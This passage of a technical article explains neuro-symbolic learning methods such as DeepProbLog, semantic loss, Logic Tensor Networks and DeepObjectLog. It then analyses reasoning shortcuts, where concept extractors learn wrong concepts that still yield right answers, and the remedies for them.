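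### DeepProbLog

Manhaeve and colleagues built this calculation into a programming language. ProbLog, which already existed, is a logic language in which each fact can have a probability. DeepProbLog adds facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. The whole program for the digit task is a declaration that a network supplies `digit`, plus one rule:

`addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2+Y2.`

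Z is the sum of pictures X and Y if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2.

To find the probability that the sum is 7, the system collects every instance of the rules that could prove it. It rewrites these as one logical formula about the digits, compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and feeds in the network's probabilities. For training, each node of the circuit also carries derivatives, which measure how much its value would change if one of those probabilities changed slightly. An addition node adds the derivatives of its inputs, and a multiplication node combines them by the product rule of calculus.

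In the example, the derivative of P(7) with respect to the probability that the first picture is a 3 is 0.6, and for a 5 it is 0.4. For the second picture, it is 0.8 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 2. Each derivative equals the probability that the other picture shows the digit that completes the sum. The network's usual training procedure needs only these four numbers to continue the calculation down to the weights. The logic uses only the network's outputs, so a programmer can replace the network with a different one.

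DeepProbLog learned the task faster and more accurately than two conventional networks. One received both pictures together and chose among the 19 possible sums. The other applied the same early layers to each picture separately, which improved its results, but not to DeepProbLog's level. But DeepProbLog was given the rule of addition, while the two networks had to infer it from examples.

In a more telling test, Manhaeve and colleagues trained the system on single digits and then tested it on three-digit numbers. They changed only the program, adding a rule that turns a list of digits into a number, and the system needed no further training. Accuracy was somewhat lower than on single digits because each sum now depended on reading six digits. A network with 19 outputs, one for each possible sum of two single digits, can't express an answer such as 63.

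A network can also fill gaps in the rules. In one experiment, DeepProbLog was given a sorting procedure but had to learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without error. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system with the same gap to fill, scored 20.65% on lists of 64 after training on lists of four. The experiment used no images, so it tested whether the network could learn a missing rule, not perception.

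### Three other ways to train from the same answer

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same sum in a training penalty called the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. For the digit pair, the loss is −ln 0.56, or about 0.58, and it falls to 0.45 after the training step described above. With the same digit probabilities, its gradient is identical to DeepProbLog's. Belle and Marcus observe in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) that the two methods do essentially the same thing when computing gradients.

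Unlike in DeepProbLog, a network trained with the semantic loss predicts the answer itself, and the rules are not used after training. Its rules are also less expressive. As *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out, the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which has no variables, whereas DeepProbLog can state one rule for lists of any length.

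In return, the penalty works with almost any network and with unlabelled pictures. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 100 labelled images and used the rest without labels, penalising the network whenever its outputs did not indicate exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of that improvement came from making the network more confident, since a simpler penalty for uncertainty reached 96.3%. Unlike the simpler penalty, the semantic loss extends directly to complicated rules.

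*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) replaces probabilities with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, "The first digit is 3" might have a truth value of 0.8. Designers have to choose an arithmetic operation to represent "and", and the choice strongly affects training.

The Łukasiewicz "and" adds the two truth values and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0. For 3 + 4 this gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. For 5 + 2 it gives 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, which becomes 0. A slightly higher value for the 5 or the 2 would still leave the result at 0, so 5 + 2 has no gradient and training pushes only towards 3 and 4.

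The problem is worse at the start of training, when the network gives each of the ten digits a value of about 0.1. Every possible explanation then has a truth value of 0, so this example produces no gradient. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows that with two statements, the gradient can vanish on up to half of the input range. The condition for a nonzero gradient becomes stricter with more statements. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), the truth values of n statements must add up to more than n − 1, so five statements need an average above 0.8.

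Another option takes the smaller of the two values. This makes 3 + 4 true to degree 0.6, but the gradient reaches only the second picture, because its value for 4 is the smaller one. Logic Tensor Networks multiply the values by default, which gives 0.48 and 0.08, as in the probability calculation. The matching "or" combines these into 0.48 + 0.08 − 0.48 × 0.08, or about 0.52. This is below their sum of 0.56 because this "or" subtracts an amount for the case in which both explanations hold, although the same picture can't be both a 3 and a 5.

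With multiplication, a low value for one statement weakens the gradient for the others, so the network may learn very little from a badly violated rule (*sLTN*, 2026). *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) addresses the numerical side of such problems by doing the whole calculation with logarithms.

Fuzzy logic can also give different values to formulas that mean the same thing. If "A" has a truth value of 0.8 and "and" is computed by multiplication, "A and A" has a value of 0.64. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write the exactly-one-digit rule in fuzzy logic. One reasonable version always had a value of 1, and another never fell below 0.99, so neither provided a usable training signal.

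Abductive learning takes the network's most probable digits and checks them against the known answer. If they conflict, it finds the nearest combination that gives that answer. The network then trains on the resulting digits as if a person had labelled them. In the example, 3 and 4 already add up to 7, so they become the labels and 5 + 2 is ignored.

If the label were 9, the method could change the first digit to get 5 + 4 or the second to get 3 + 6. Both change one digit, so counting changes can't separate them. A distance based on the network's probabilities would favour 5 + 4, since the network gave the 5 a probability of 0.2 and the 6 a probability of zero. Because the method searches for the correction, the rules don't need derivatives and can be ordinary logic or program code. Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks both tend to get stuck in poor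 solutions more often than the probabilistic methods do.

| Method | Result for "the sum is 7" | Explanations that contribute to training | Does it exclude answers that break the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Probability 0.56 | 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 | Yes |
| Semantic loss | Penalty 0.58 | 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 | No |
| Logic Tensor Network, multiplication | Truth value 0.52 | 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 | Not always |
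| Logic Tensor Network, Łukasiewicz | Truth value 0.40 | 3 + 4 only | Not always |
| Abductive learning | Labels 3 and 4 | 3 + 4 only | Yes |

### Which answers obey the rules

DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that no assignment of concepts supports under the rules, so it never returns such an answer. Abductive learning uses the rules to derive its final answer from the predicted concepts, which also excludes violations. A Logic Tensor Network picks the most probable concepts and then the answer that best satisfies the rules. This fails when the concepts themselves already break a rule. For example, if the rules forbid a traffic light to be red and green at once but the extractor reports both, the network still returns an answer, even though no answer can satisfy the rules.

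The semantic loss does not guarantee that outputs obey the rules unless training reduces the penalty to exactly zero, and even then the network can violate them on new images. Xu and colleagues measured how often violations occur on two deliberately hard tasks. In the first, a small network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. Adding the penalty raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, but only 28.5% of outputs were the correct shortest path. In the second task, ranking types of sushi by a person's preferences, the penalty raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%.

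Even the strict guarantee ensures only that some readings of the pictures support the answer, and these need not include the likeliest reading of each picture on its own. Suppose that the network gives each of two pictures a probability of 0.4 for a 1, 0.3 for a 2 and 0.3 for a 3. The likeliest reading of both pictures is 1, but their sum, 2, has a probability of only 0.16. The sum 4 has a probability of 0.33, because 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 all contribute. DeepProbLog therefore answers 4. A user who inspects only the likeliest digits would see 1 + 1 = 4, although 4 is more likely to be correct than 2 if the probabilities are accurate.

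### What exact summation costs

The number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so two digits have 100 combinations and ten digits have ten billion. Marconato and colleagues identify the sum as a case of weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. This problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method is efficient for every set of rules.

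Many sets of rules have structure that makes the sum much shorter. A program can add ten digits one at a time, keeping only a probability for each running total. There are never more than 91 totals, from 0 to 90, so the program needs about 4,000 multiplications and doesn't have to enumerate all ten billion combinations. This works because the next step depends only on the total so far, not on which digits produced it.

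Compiling the rules into a circuit automates the search for shortcuts like this. The compiler rewrites the rules so that the branches of every "or" exclude each other and the branches of every "and" share no concepts. It can then replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication without counting anything twice or treating related facts as independent. Computing the circuit's value and all its derivatives takes time proportional to its size. For the rule that exactly one of n statements is true, Xu and colleagues report that this reduces the work from order n² to order n.

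The saving depends on the circuit being small. Compilation is efficient when each concept interacts with only a few others in a suitably simple pattern, but exact compilation is provably hard for some rules. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) compiles many neuro-symbolic languages into optimised circuits within PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. Developers therefore don't have to build a compiler for each language, but the hardest rules remain just as hard to compile.

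Circuits also run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs), the hardware that makes neural networks fast. GPUs work best when they apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers, but logical inference jumps between scattered places in memory. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed six neuro-symbolic systems on an NVIDIA A6000. The symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time. The largest share was in AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, although those parts performed only 19% of its arithmetic. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, reached 97% of the processor's possible throughput, compared with 35% for a typical probability calculation and 15% for logic.

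Five of the six systems use a language model as their neural part, so these figures apply only loosely to image systems. The closest to an image system is NeuroPC, a classifier that combines an ordinary network with a probabilistic circuit and spends almost equal time on each. All the measurements were made on trained systems in use, whereas training repeats the inference for every example. Wan and colleagues also designed a processor for the symbolic part. Its simulated speed was 12 times the measured speed of a desktop GPU and 50 times that of a small embedded GPU.

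### DeepObjectLog: finding the objects as well

The digit task supplies the two digits already cut out, so the network has to learn what each digit is, but not how many there are or where they are. NS-VQA and the Concept Learner depended on detectors trained on thousands of images with outlined objects. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, removed this requirement as well. Their system, DeepObjectLog, receives a whole picture and one label, such as the sum of all the digits in it.

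The perception part uses slot attention, in which a fixed number of "slots" compete to account for different regions of the picture. The same small networks process each slot and output the probability that it contains an object and a probability for each class the object could belong to. A logic program then sums over every combination of present and absent objects and their classes. A slot that contains no object adds nothing to the total.

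In the digit example, training on the sum can also teach the system what counts as an object. Suppose the picture has the two digits from before and a third slot that has landed on a smudge. The system gives the smudge a probability of 0.1 of being an object, and would read it as a 2 if it were an object. If the smudge is not an object, the sum is 7 with probability 0.56, as before. If it is a 2, the other digits must add up to 5, which has a probability of 0.32. The total probability of 7 is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.536. Making the smudge less likely to be an object would raise this total, so training lowers that probability, even though nobody has labelled any objects.

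A second training signal comes from reconstruction. A decoder redraws the picture from the slots, and the training objective penalises differences from the original. This matters for a digit 0, because missing it doesn't change the sum and so wouldn't be penalised by the logic alone.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of computer-generated task. The first used pictures of up to three digits, labelled with their sum. The second used one to four playing cards, labelled with the type of poker hand. The third used pairs of CLEVR scenes with up to six objects each, labelled with the total number of objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Rules without slots" is a system that combines the same logic with a conventional network, which has a separate output for each possible object. A dash means there is no result, usually because the design can't produce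 the answer.

| Test | DeepObjectLog | Rules without slots | Best network without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, familiar combinations | 94.3 | 90.7 | 98.9 |
| Digits, new combinations | 90.0 | 35.8 | 52.3 |
| Two digits, after training on none, one and three | 62.3 | 33.3 | 24.9 |
| Four digits | 69.7 | – | 52.2 |
| Five digits | 44.1 | – | 25.1 |
| Five digits, sums above the training range | 46.7 | – | – |
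| Cards, familiar hands | 97.9 | 80.2 | 99.9 |
| Three of a kind, a new rule | 72.2 | 0.5 | – |
| Familiar hand with a fifth card | 78.5 | – | 44.3 |
| Full house, a new rule and a fifth card | 78.2 | – | – |
| CLEVR pairs, up to six objects per scene | 93.1 | – | 97.0 |
| CLEVR pairs with a seven-object scene | 59.8 | – | 3.4 |
| The same, totals above the training range | 28.6 | – | – |

On familiar data, networks without rules were slightly better. DeepObjectLog did better when the combinations, the number of objects or the rules changed. Neither its slots nor its rules explain this advantage alone. On new combinations of digits, the system with rules but no slots reached only 35.8% accuracy, and a network with the same kind of slots but no rules reached 18.3%. DeepObjectLog's own accuracy on new combinations fell to 64.1% when it treated "no object" as another class instead of separately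 estimating whether each slot held an object.

The results for new rules most clearly support the idea that the same perception network can serve several problems. For "three of a kind", the researchers added a rule to the program and left the perception network unchanged. Networks without rules have no output for an unseen type of hand, so they couldn't be tested this way. Scores varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of 17 points for three of a kind and 19 for a full house.

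Accuracy still fell steeply as scenes grew, to 44.1% for five digits, and someone has to raise the number of slots by hand before the system can process a larger scene. Concept accuracy was also lower than task accuracy. On new combinations of digits, the system got 90.0% of the sums right but identified every object correctly in only 65.5% of the pictures. Without reconstruction, the sums were almost as accurate, at 89.6%, but concept accuracy dropped to 52.2%. For the cards, concept accuracy was only 32.0% even on familiar hands, because the rules depend only on which cards match, not on their ranks. Labelling the cards in 1% of the training images raised it to 99.6%.

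Colamonaco and colleagues also tested two general VLMs. The better one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was correct in 59.9% of cases when adding new combinations of digits and 14.4% when adding five digits. It is a small model from early 2025 with no training on this task, so its scores show that the task isn't trivial but don't indicate how well current VLMs would do. On COCOLogic, a set of photographs sorted by logical rules about their contents, DeepObjectLog had about the same task accuracy as a comparable network without rules.

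Exact summation slows training. With three digits, DeepObjectLog completed 7.7 training steps per second, compared with 12.3 for the slot-based network without rules. With six digits, the speeds were 1.7 and 5.7. With ten, DeepObjectLog fell below one step per second, the point at which Colamonaco and colleagues stopped measuring. They then trained a small network to approximate the logical calculation, which raised the speed with ten digits to 4.3 steps per second. They present this as a proof of concept and report its speed but not its accuracy.

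### SoftReason and the "gradient gap"

AbdAlmageed (2026) argues in *SoftReason* that existing neuro-symbolic systems, including DeepProbLog, share a basic flaw, a "gradient gap" between perception and reasoning. According to the paper, these systems convert the network's predictions into discrete symbols before reasoning begins, which discards the network's uncertainty and prevents reasoning from influencing what perception learns.

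The description doesn't fit DeepProbLog. In the digit example, the logic receives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 rather than a decision that the digit is a 3, and it returns derivatives of 0.6 and 0.4 to the network. The digits are discrete values, but the system doesn't have to choose one before reasoning. The derivatives change how the network classifies digits, so reasoning influences what perception learns. AbdAlmageed acknowledges in a review of earlier work that DeepProbLog lets neural predictions take part in logical inference. The gap does exist in NS-VQA, whose scene parser is trained separately and passes on a finished table, and in programs such as those of VisProg and ViperGPT.

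SoftReason differs mainly in that it learns its rules, so nobody has to write them. It takes photographs of well-known people and answers questions that require facts about them. For each photograph, it considers up to 20 candidate entities and 100 relations, such as "born in". It stores a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 40,000 possible facts that link two entities by a relation. It then reasons by combining two facts into a third. For example, if a person was born in a city and the city lies in a country, the person was born in that country. SoftReason learns which relations to chain, using eight adjustable mixtures of relations, and repeats the combining step three times.

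Each repetition can only raise a fact's value. If a fact stands at 0.5 and a new chain supports it with 0.4, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A chain's support is averaged over all the candidates for its middle link, whereas in ordinary logic one convincing link would be enough to prove the conclusion. With 20 candidates, a single link with a value of 0.9 yields a support of only about 0.11. Later layers can learn to compensate for this, but the system's steps still only resemble logical deduction, and because the rules are learned mixtures, its answers carry no guarantee like DeepProbLog's.

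On KVQA, a benchmark of such questions, SoftReason answered 94.3% correctly, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system in AbdAlmageed's comparison. The experiment doesn't show that closing a gradient gap caused the difference, because the comparison doesn't include a version of SoftReason with a discrete interface and everything else unchanged. The earlier systems also date from 2022 or before, and they don't include DeepProbLog or Scallop, a similar differentiable system. The image encoder is frozen, so the gradient from the answer adjusts only the layers that interpret the encoder's output.

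The evidence for deduction is limited as well. The test contains no three-step questions, and SoftReason scored higher on two-step questions (98.2%) than on one-step questions (93.2%), which suggests that the two groups differ in more than the number of steps. SoftReason uses a database of facts during training but not when it answers. A photograph doesn't show where someone was born, so the model must have stored such facts in its weights. It could therefore answer a two-step question correctly by recalling the conclusion directly.

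## What can be proved about concepts learned from answers alone

DeepProbLog and similar methods train the concept extractor on final answers, so nothing in the training checks the concepts. Suppose the training set for digit addition has only two items: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 has learned a reasoning shortcut, because it gets every digit wrong but still gets both sums right (3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5).

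More data removes this shortcut. Marconato and colleagues, who give the example, add a pair of 5s with the sum 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8. The first pair forces the network to read 5 as 5, and the correct readings of 3, 4 and 2 then follow one after another. In other tasks, a shortcut can survive even if the training set contains every possible scene and unlimited pictures of each.

### Pedestrians and red lights

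BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam photographs, 16,082 of them for training. The task is to decide which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. The photographs come with labels for 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a red light, so researchers can check what an extractor has learned. The simplified rule from the fallen-tree example, to stop only for a pedestrian or a red light, comes from this task.

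An extractor that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian always gives the right answer under this rule. But an ambulance in an emergency may pass red lights and must still stop for pedestrians, so with the same extractor it would stop for red lights and fail to stop for pedestrians.

| In the picture | What the extractor reports | Ordinary rule: right answer | Ordinary rule: system's answer | Emergency rule: right answer | Emergency rule: system's answer |
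|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | Both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The system's answer is right in every row under the ordinary rule, so no number of photographs labelled "go" or "stop" can reveal the swap. But an ambulance using the emergency rule waits at a red light when nobody is in the road and drives on when there is a pedestrian.

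The swap also undermines two other benefits of explicit concepts, explanation and verification. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light is red. If engineers prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, their proof applies to red lights instead of pedestrians. The swap does no harm if the system only has to answer the original question on the same kind of pictures.

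To state this formally, let g be the true combination of concepts in a picture, and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for it. A remapping α specifies which combination the extractor reports for each true one. It is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the correct reading for at least one combination and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

If several combinations lead to the same answer, a shortcut can score exactly as well as the correct reading, even with infinite data.

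### Counting the shortcuts

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose each picture shows two handwritten bits, and the label is their XOR. A remapping can send each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings.

The pairs 00 and 11 both have the answer 0. To keep the answers right, the extractor must report each of them as either 00 or 11, which can happen in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The pairs 01 and 10 must likewise each be reported as either 01 or 10, which gives another 4 ways. So 4 × 4 = 16 remappings preserve every answer. One is the correct reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. One of the shortcuts reports 00 for any two equal bits and 01 for any two different ones, so the extractor has learned whether the bits are equal but not what each bit is.

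The number of shortcuts falls sharply if the same network reads each bit separately. It then has only four options: read both values correctly, swap 0 and 1, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two give the answer 0 for every picture, which is wrong half the time, so swapping 0 and 1 is the only shortcut left.

The counting theorem generalises this calculation:

number of shortcuts = Σ [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

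The sum runs over all the remappings the network can learn. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and subtracting 1 leaves out the correct reading. The theorem assumes that the answer depends on the picture only through the concepts, that each picture has exactly one correct combination of concepts, and that each combination has exactly one answer. It counts only remappings that map each true combination to a single reported one. The count is the same for DeepProbLog, abductive learning and the other methods, because they all give the same answer when the extractor is certain.

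If the network can learn any remapping and the data cover every combination, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of remappings that preserve the answers by Mᴹ. In the driving example, three of the four combinations mean "stop", so there are 3³ = 27 such remappings. Adding a third concept that the rule ignores, such as a green light, raises this to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. For the sum of two digits, the total exceeds 10⁷⁸ if one network reads both pictures together. If the same network reads each picture separately, only the correct reading remains, because two pictures of the digit d have the sum 2d and the network must therefore read each as d.

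The formula also covers combinations missing from the training data. An unrestricted network can read a missing combination in any way without losing accuracy, so the count cannot be zero when any are missing. Reading each digit separately helps here too, because what the network learns about a digit in one pair applies to every other pair that contains it.

*A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that computes the count before any training, by turning the condition into a logical formula and counting its solutions. For the task of deciding whether three bits are all 1, with every combination in the data, it finds 6 valid remappings, including the correct one. These are the 3! ways of ordering the bits. The XOR of three bits has 24, because flipping any two of them also leaves the answer unchanged.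 With a single training example, the XOR task has 192.

### When right answers guarantee right concepts

A count of zero doesn't prove that the extractor learns the right concepts, because it can also divide its probability between several readings. The identifiability theorem covers these mixtures. It keeps the counting theorem's three assumptions and adds that mixing two concept combinations with different answers must lower the probability the inference layer gives to its top answer. DeepProbLog satisfies this condition. If the extractor gives the digit pair (0, 1) a probability of 1, DeepProbLog gives the sum 1 a probability of 1, but if the extractor splits its probability equally between (0, 1) and (0, 2), the sums 1 and 2 each get 0.5. Logic Tensor Networks satisfy the condition only with suitable versions of "and" and "or".

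Under these assumptions, if the count is zero, any system that fits the answers as well as possible on unlimited data has learned the correct concepts. This is the strongest positive result available for training on answers alone, but real training only approximates such a fit.

Nearly right answers do not in general imply nearly right concepts. Marconato and colleagues restate a theorem by Yang and colleagues that depends on how specific the rules are, measured as the number of concept combinations that an answer rules out, averaged over the answers in the data. In the driving example with two concepts, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if both answers are equally common. The maximum would be 3, with each answer leaving only one possible combination. Whenever the average is below the maximum and the network is unrestricted, there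 is an extractor that gets every answer right while its error on the concepts grows without limit. The error here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts. The theorem does not show that training will find such an extractor.

Wang and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for a network that reads each of k objects separately. It requires the rules to be unambiguous, meaning that if all k objects have the same value, the answer must reveal that value. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. XOR fails it because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1.

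If the rules are unambiguous, then as the answer error approaches zero, the concept error is at most proportional to its k-th root, where k is the number of objects. Ignoring the constant, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% with two objects and 32% with four. The number of training examples that guarantees a concept error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so halving ε multiplies that number by about four with two objects and sixteen with four. These are worst-case bounds, and training may do much better. If the rules are ambiguous, a system can get every answer right and every concept wrong, as in the example of the swapped bits.

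Suitable rules also need suitable training data. Addition is unambiguous, but a network trained only on 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 can learn a shortcut even if it reads each digit separately. The guarantee depends on training data that includes pairs of equal digits.

### Why these systems cannot express their doubt

If the answers fit several readings of the concepts, a system should at least report its uncertainty. Most neuro-symbolic systems can't do this properly, because they treat concepts as independent given the picture. They store one probability for each concept and multiply them, as in the digit calculation 0.8 × 0.6.

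In the XOR task, where the same network reads both bits, a picture showing 1 and 0 has the answer 1. That answer fits both the correct reading, (1, 0), and the swapped one, (0, 1), so a system that is properly uncertain would give each reading a probability of 0.5. If the system treats the bits as independent, it has to express this uncertainty by giving each bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1. Every pair then gets a probability of 0.25, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), which are impossible because their XOR is 0. This leaves the right answer with a probability of only 0.5, so training penalises the system and pushes it towards full confidence in one of the two readings.

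The same thing happens in the car. Suppose there is a pedestrian in the road and the extractor can't determine whether "pedestrian" or "red light" is the right name. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, it puts 0.25 on the combination in which neither is present, and therefore on "go".

Van Krieken and colleagues proved that independence prevents this kind of doubt for most inference layers. Song and Hoehndorf (2026) write in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that the best solutions then form separate regions, and that the random starting weights determine which region training reaches. Two copies of the same system, trained on the same data, can therefore learn different concepts and be equally confident in them.

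A method called bears uses such disagreements. It trains an ensemble of concept extractors, usually 5 to 10, to get the answers right, with an extra term in the training objective that rewards disagreement about the concepts. It then averages their predictions. One extractor might label every pedestrian a red light while another labels every red light a pedestrian, so the average is uncertain about both concepts. If the rules and data fully determine "green light", the extractors have to agree on it, and the average stays confident.

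NeSyDM achieves something similar with a single diffusion model. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, each conditioned on the values already revealed. In the XOR example, it can set the first bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and then make the second bit the opposite, which gives the impossible pairs zero probability. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence fits its accuracy, and in concept accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

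Both methods are useful for showing which concepts a person should distrust or label first, but neither removes shortcuts. Researchers needed fewer labels when they requested them for the concepts bears rated most uncertain than when they used an ordinary system's confidence scores.

### Symmetries of the rules

The driving shortcut exists because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) analyse shortcuts as symmetries of this kind. In their introductory example, a network's four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The only other rules are that the first and fourth outputs add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments fit, because 0 and 3 can go to either pair of outputs, with 1 and 2 going to the other, and each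 pair can be in either order. Labelling the second output as 1 leaves two assignments, and labelling the first or fourth output as well leaves only the intended one.

A natural test for shortcuts is to swap two concept values and check whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that every such swap breaks the rules if a task has no shortcuts, but this is also true of some tasks that do have shortcuts. Suppose the rules require 1 to follow 0, 2 to follow 1, and 0 to follow 2. Swapping any two digits breaks these rules, but replacing each digit with the next one in the cycle does not, so the task has a shortcut that the test misses.

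Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper provides one program that performs this check and another that adds constraints until only the intended reading is left.

Most of this analysis considers only one-to-one readings, in which two different digits never get the same name, so it can miss some shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, a standard test task, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The correct reading is the only one-to-one reading that fits. But a network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, also gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The checking program can include such readings if the user asks for them.

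Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out another limit. The definition of symmetry applies one relabelling to all concepts, which makes no sense when colour has two possible values and shape has three. Padding the lists of values to equal length gives misleading results. On one task with rendered objects, padding made 90.91% of the pairs of valid readings appear unconnected by any symmetry, compared with 0% when each concept had its own relabelling.

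Xu also trained networks on digit arithmetic and looked for pictures that they misread while still giving the right answer. There were 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, and all of them involved multiplying by 0, where misreading the other digit makes no difference. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the part of 0, all the cases involved 7 instead. Random misreadings at the networks' usual error rates would have produced about 6.2 cases per training run, and the actual number was 9.4. Most of these cases were therefore ordinary reading errors that didn't change the answer, rather than a consistent wrong reading like the swap of pedestrians and red lights.

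### Remedies and their costs

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the readings that the network can learn. Most remedies reduce this number by changing one of these factors, but the two methods for expressing doubt do not change it.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label the concepts, in the worst case for every combination | Provably fewer, and none with enough labels |
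| Several tasks at once | Answers for the additional tasks | Provably fewer, but how many remain depends on the tasks |
| Prototypes | One or a few labelled examples per concept | As few as with full concept labels, if the concepts form separate clusters |
| Reconstruction | A second network that redraws the picture | Excludes readings that merge things that look different |
| Separate processing of objects | A way to isolate each object | Excludes readings that mix up objects |
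| Ensemble (bears) | Training 5 to 10 extractors | Removes none, but shows which concepts are doubtful |
| Diffusion (NeSyDM) | A more complex extractor | Removes none, but shows which concepts are doubtful |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network may fit them on the labelled combinations and still misclassify the concepts in the rest. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels and prototypes each eliminated shortcuts in tasks with digits, coloured shapes and rendered objects, but neither did so on BDD-OIA.

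Adding a second task works only if it rules out the wrong readings that the first task allows. Suppose that for the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 the system must give the sum and also say whether the first digit is larger. A system that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets every answer right. Asking for the sum and the product instead would not be enough, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither. Marconato and colleagues recommend this combination and mistakenly state that only the correct reading satisfies both. The sum and the difference would work, since 4 and 5 are the only numbers with the sum 9 and the difference −1.

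This remedy may partly explain why the Concept Learner identified object properties so accurately without labels for them. Many of its training questions asked directly for a colour or shape, and the answers to those are practically concept labels.

Prototypes need the least human work of the remedies that use labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses one labelled picture of each concept, plus altered copies of it. Its system, Soft-PNet, converts pictures into points in a space and classifies a new picture by its distance from the labelled ones. If two digits add up to 10, nine pairs are possible, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. The system lists such candidates, gives more weight to those that match the labelled pictures better, and trains the network towards the weighted average.

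On MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training pairs contain either two even or two odd digits, Soft-PNet read 96% of the digits correctly, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. On 4-by-4 Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid, Soft-PNet read 99% correctly and the other search 32%. The Sudoku labels alone cannot determine the digits, because a valid board stays valid when its digits are renamed, so 4! = 24 readings preserve every answer. An earlier prototype method with a specially designed training objective matched Soft-PNet's concept accuracy or came close to it, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labelled pictures. Soft-PNet's contribution is using the same objective for every task, with up to 50% less training time per pass through the data.

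Reconstruction, which DeepObjectLog also uses, rules out the shortcut in the two-item addition task that maps both 2 and 5 to 4, because the symbol 4 doesn't determine which of the two digits the second network should draw. It doesn't rule out the shortcut that maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4, because each digit still has its own symbol. Reconstruction is also much harder to apply to photographs, where the network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a busy street.

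Processing objects separately works very well for digits that are already cropped. In a street scene, the system first has to find the objects, and errors in finding them affect the concepts it learns. Even with separate processing, the system can still confuse colour with shape, because both belong to the same object.

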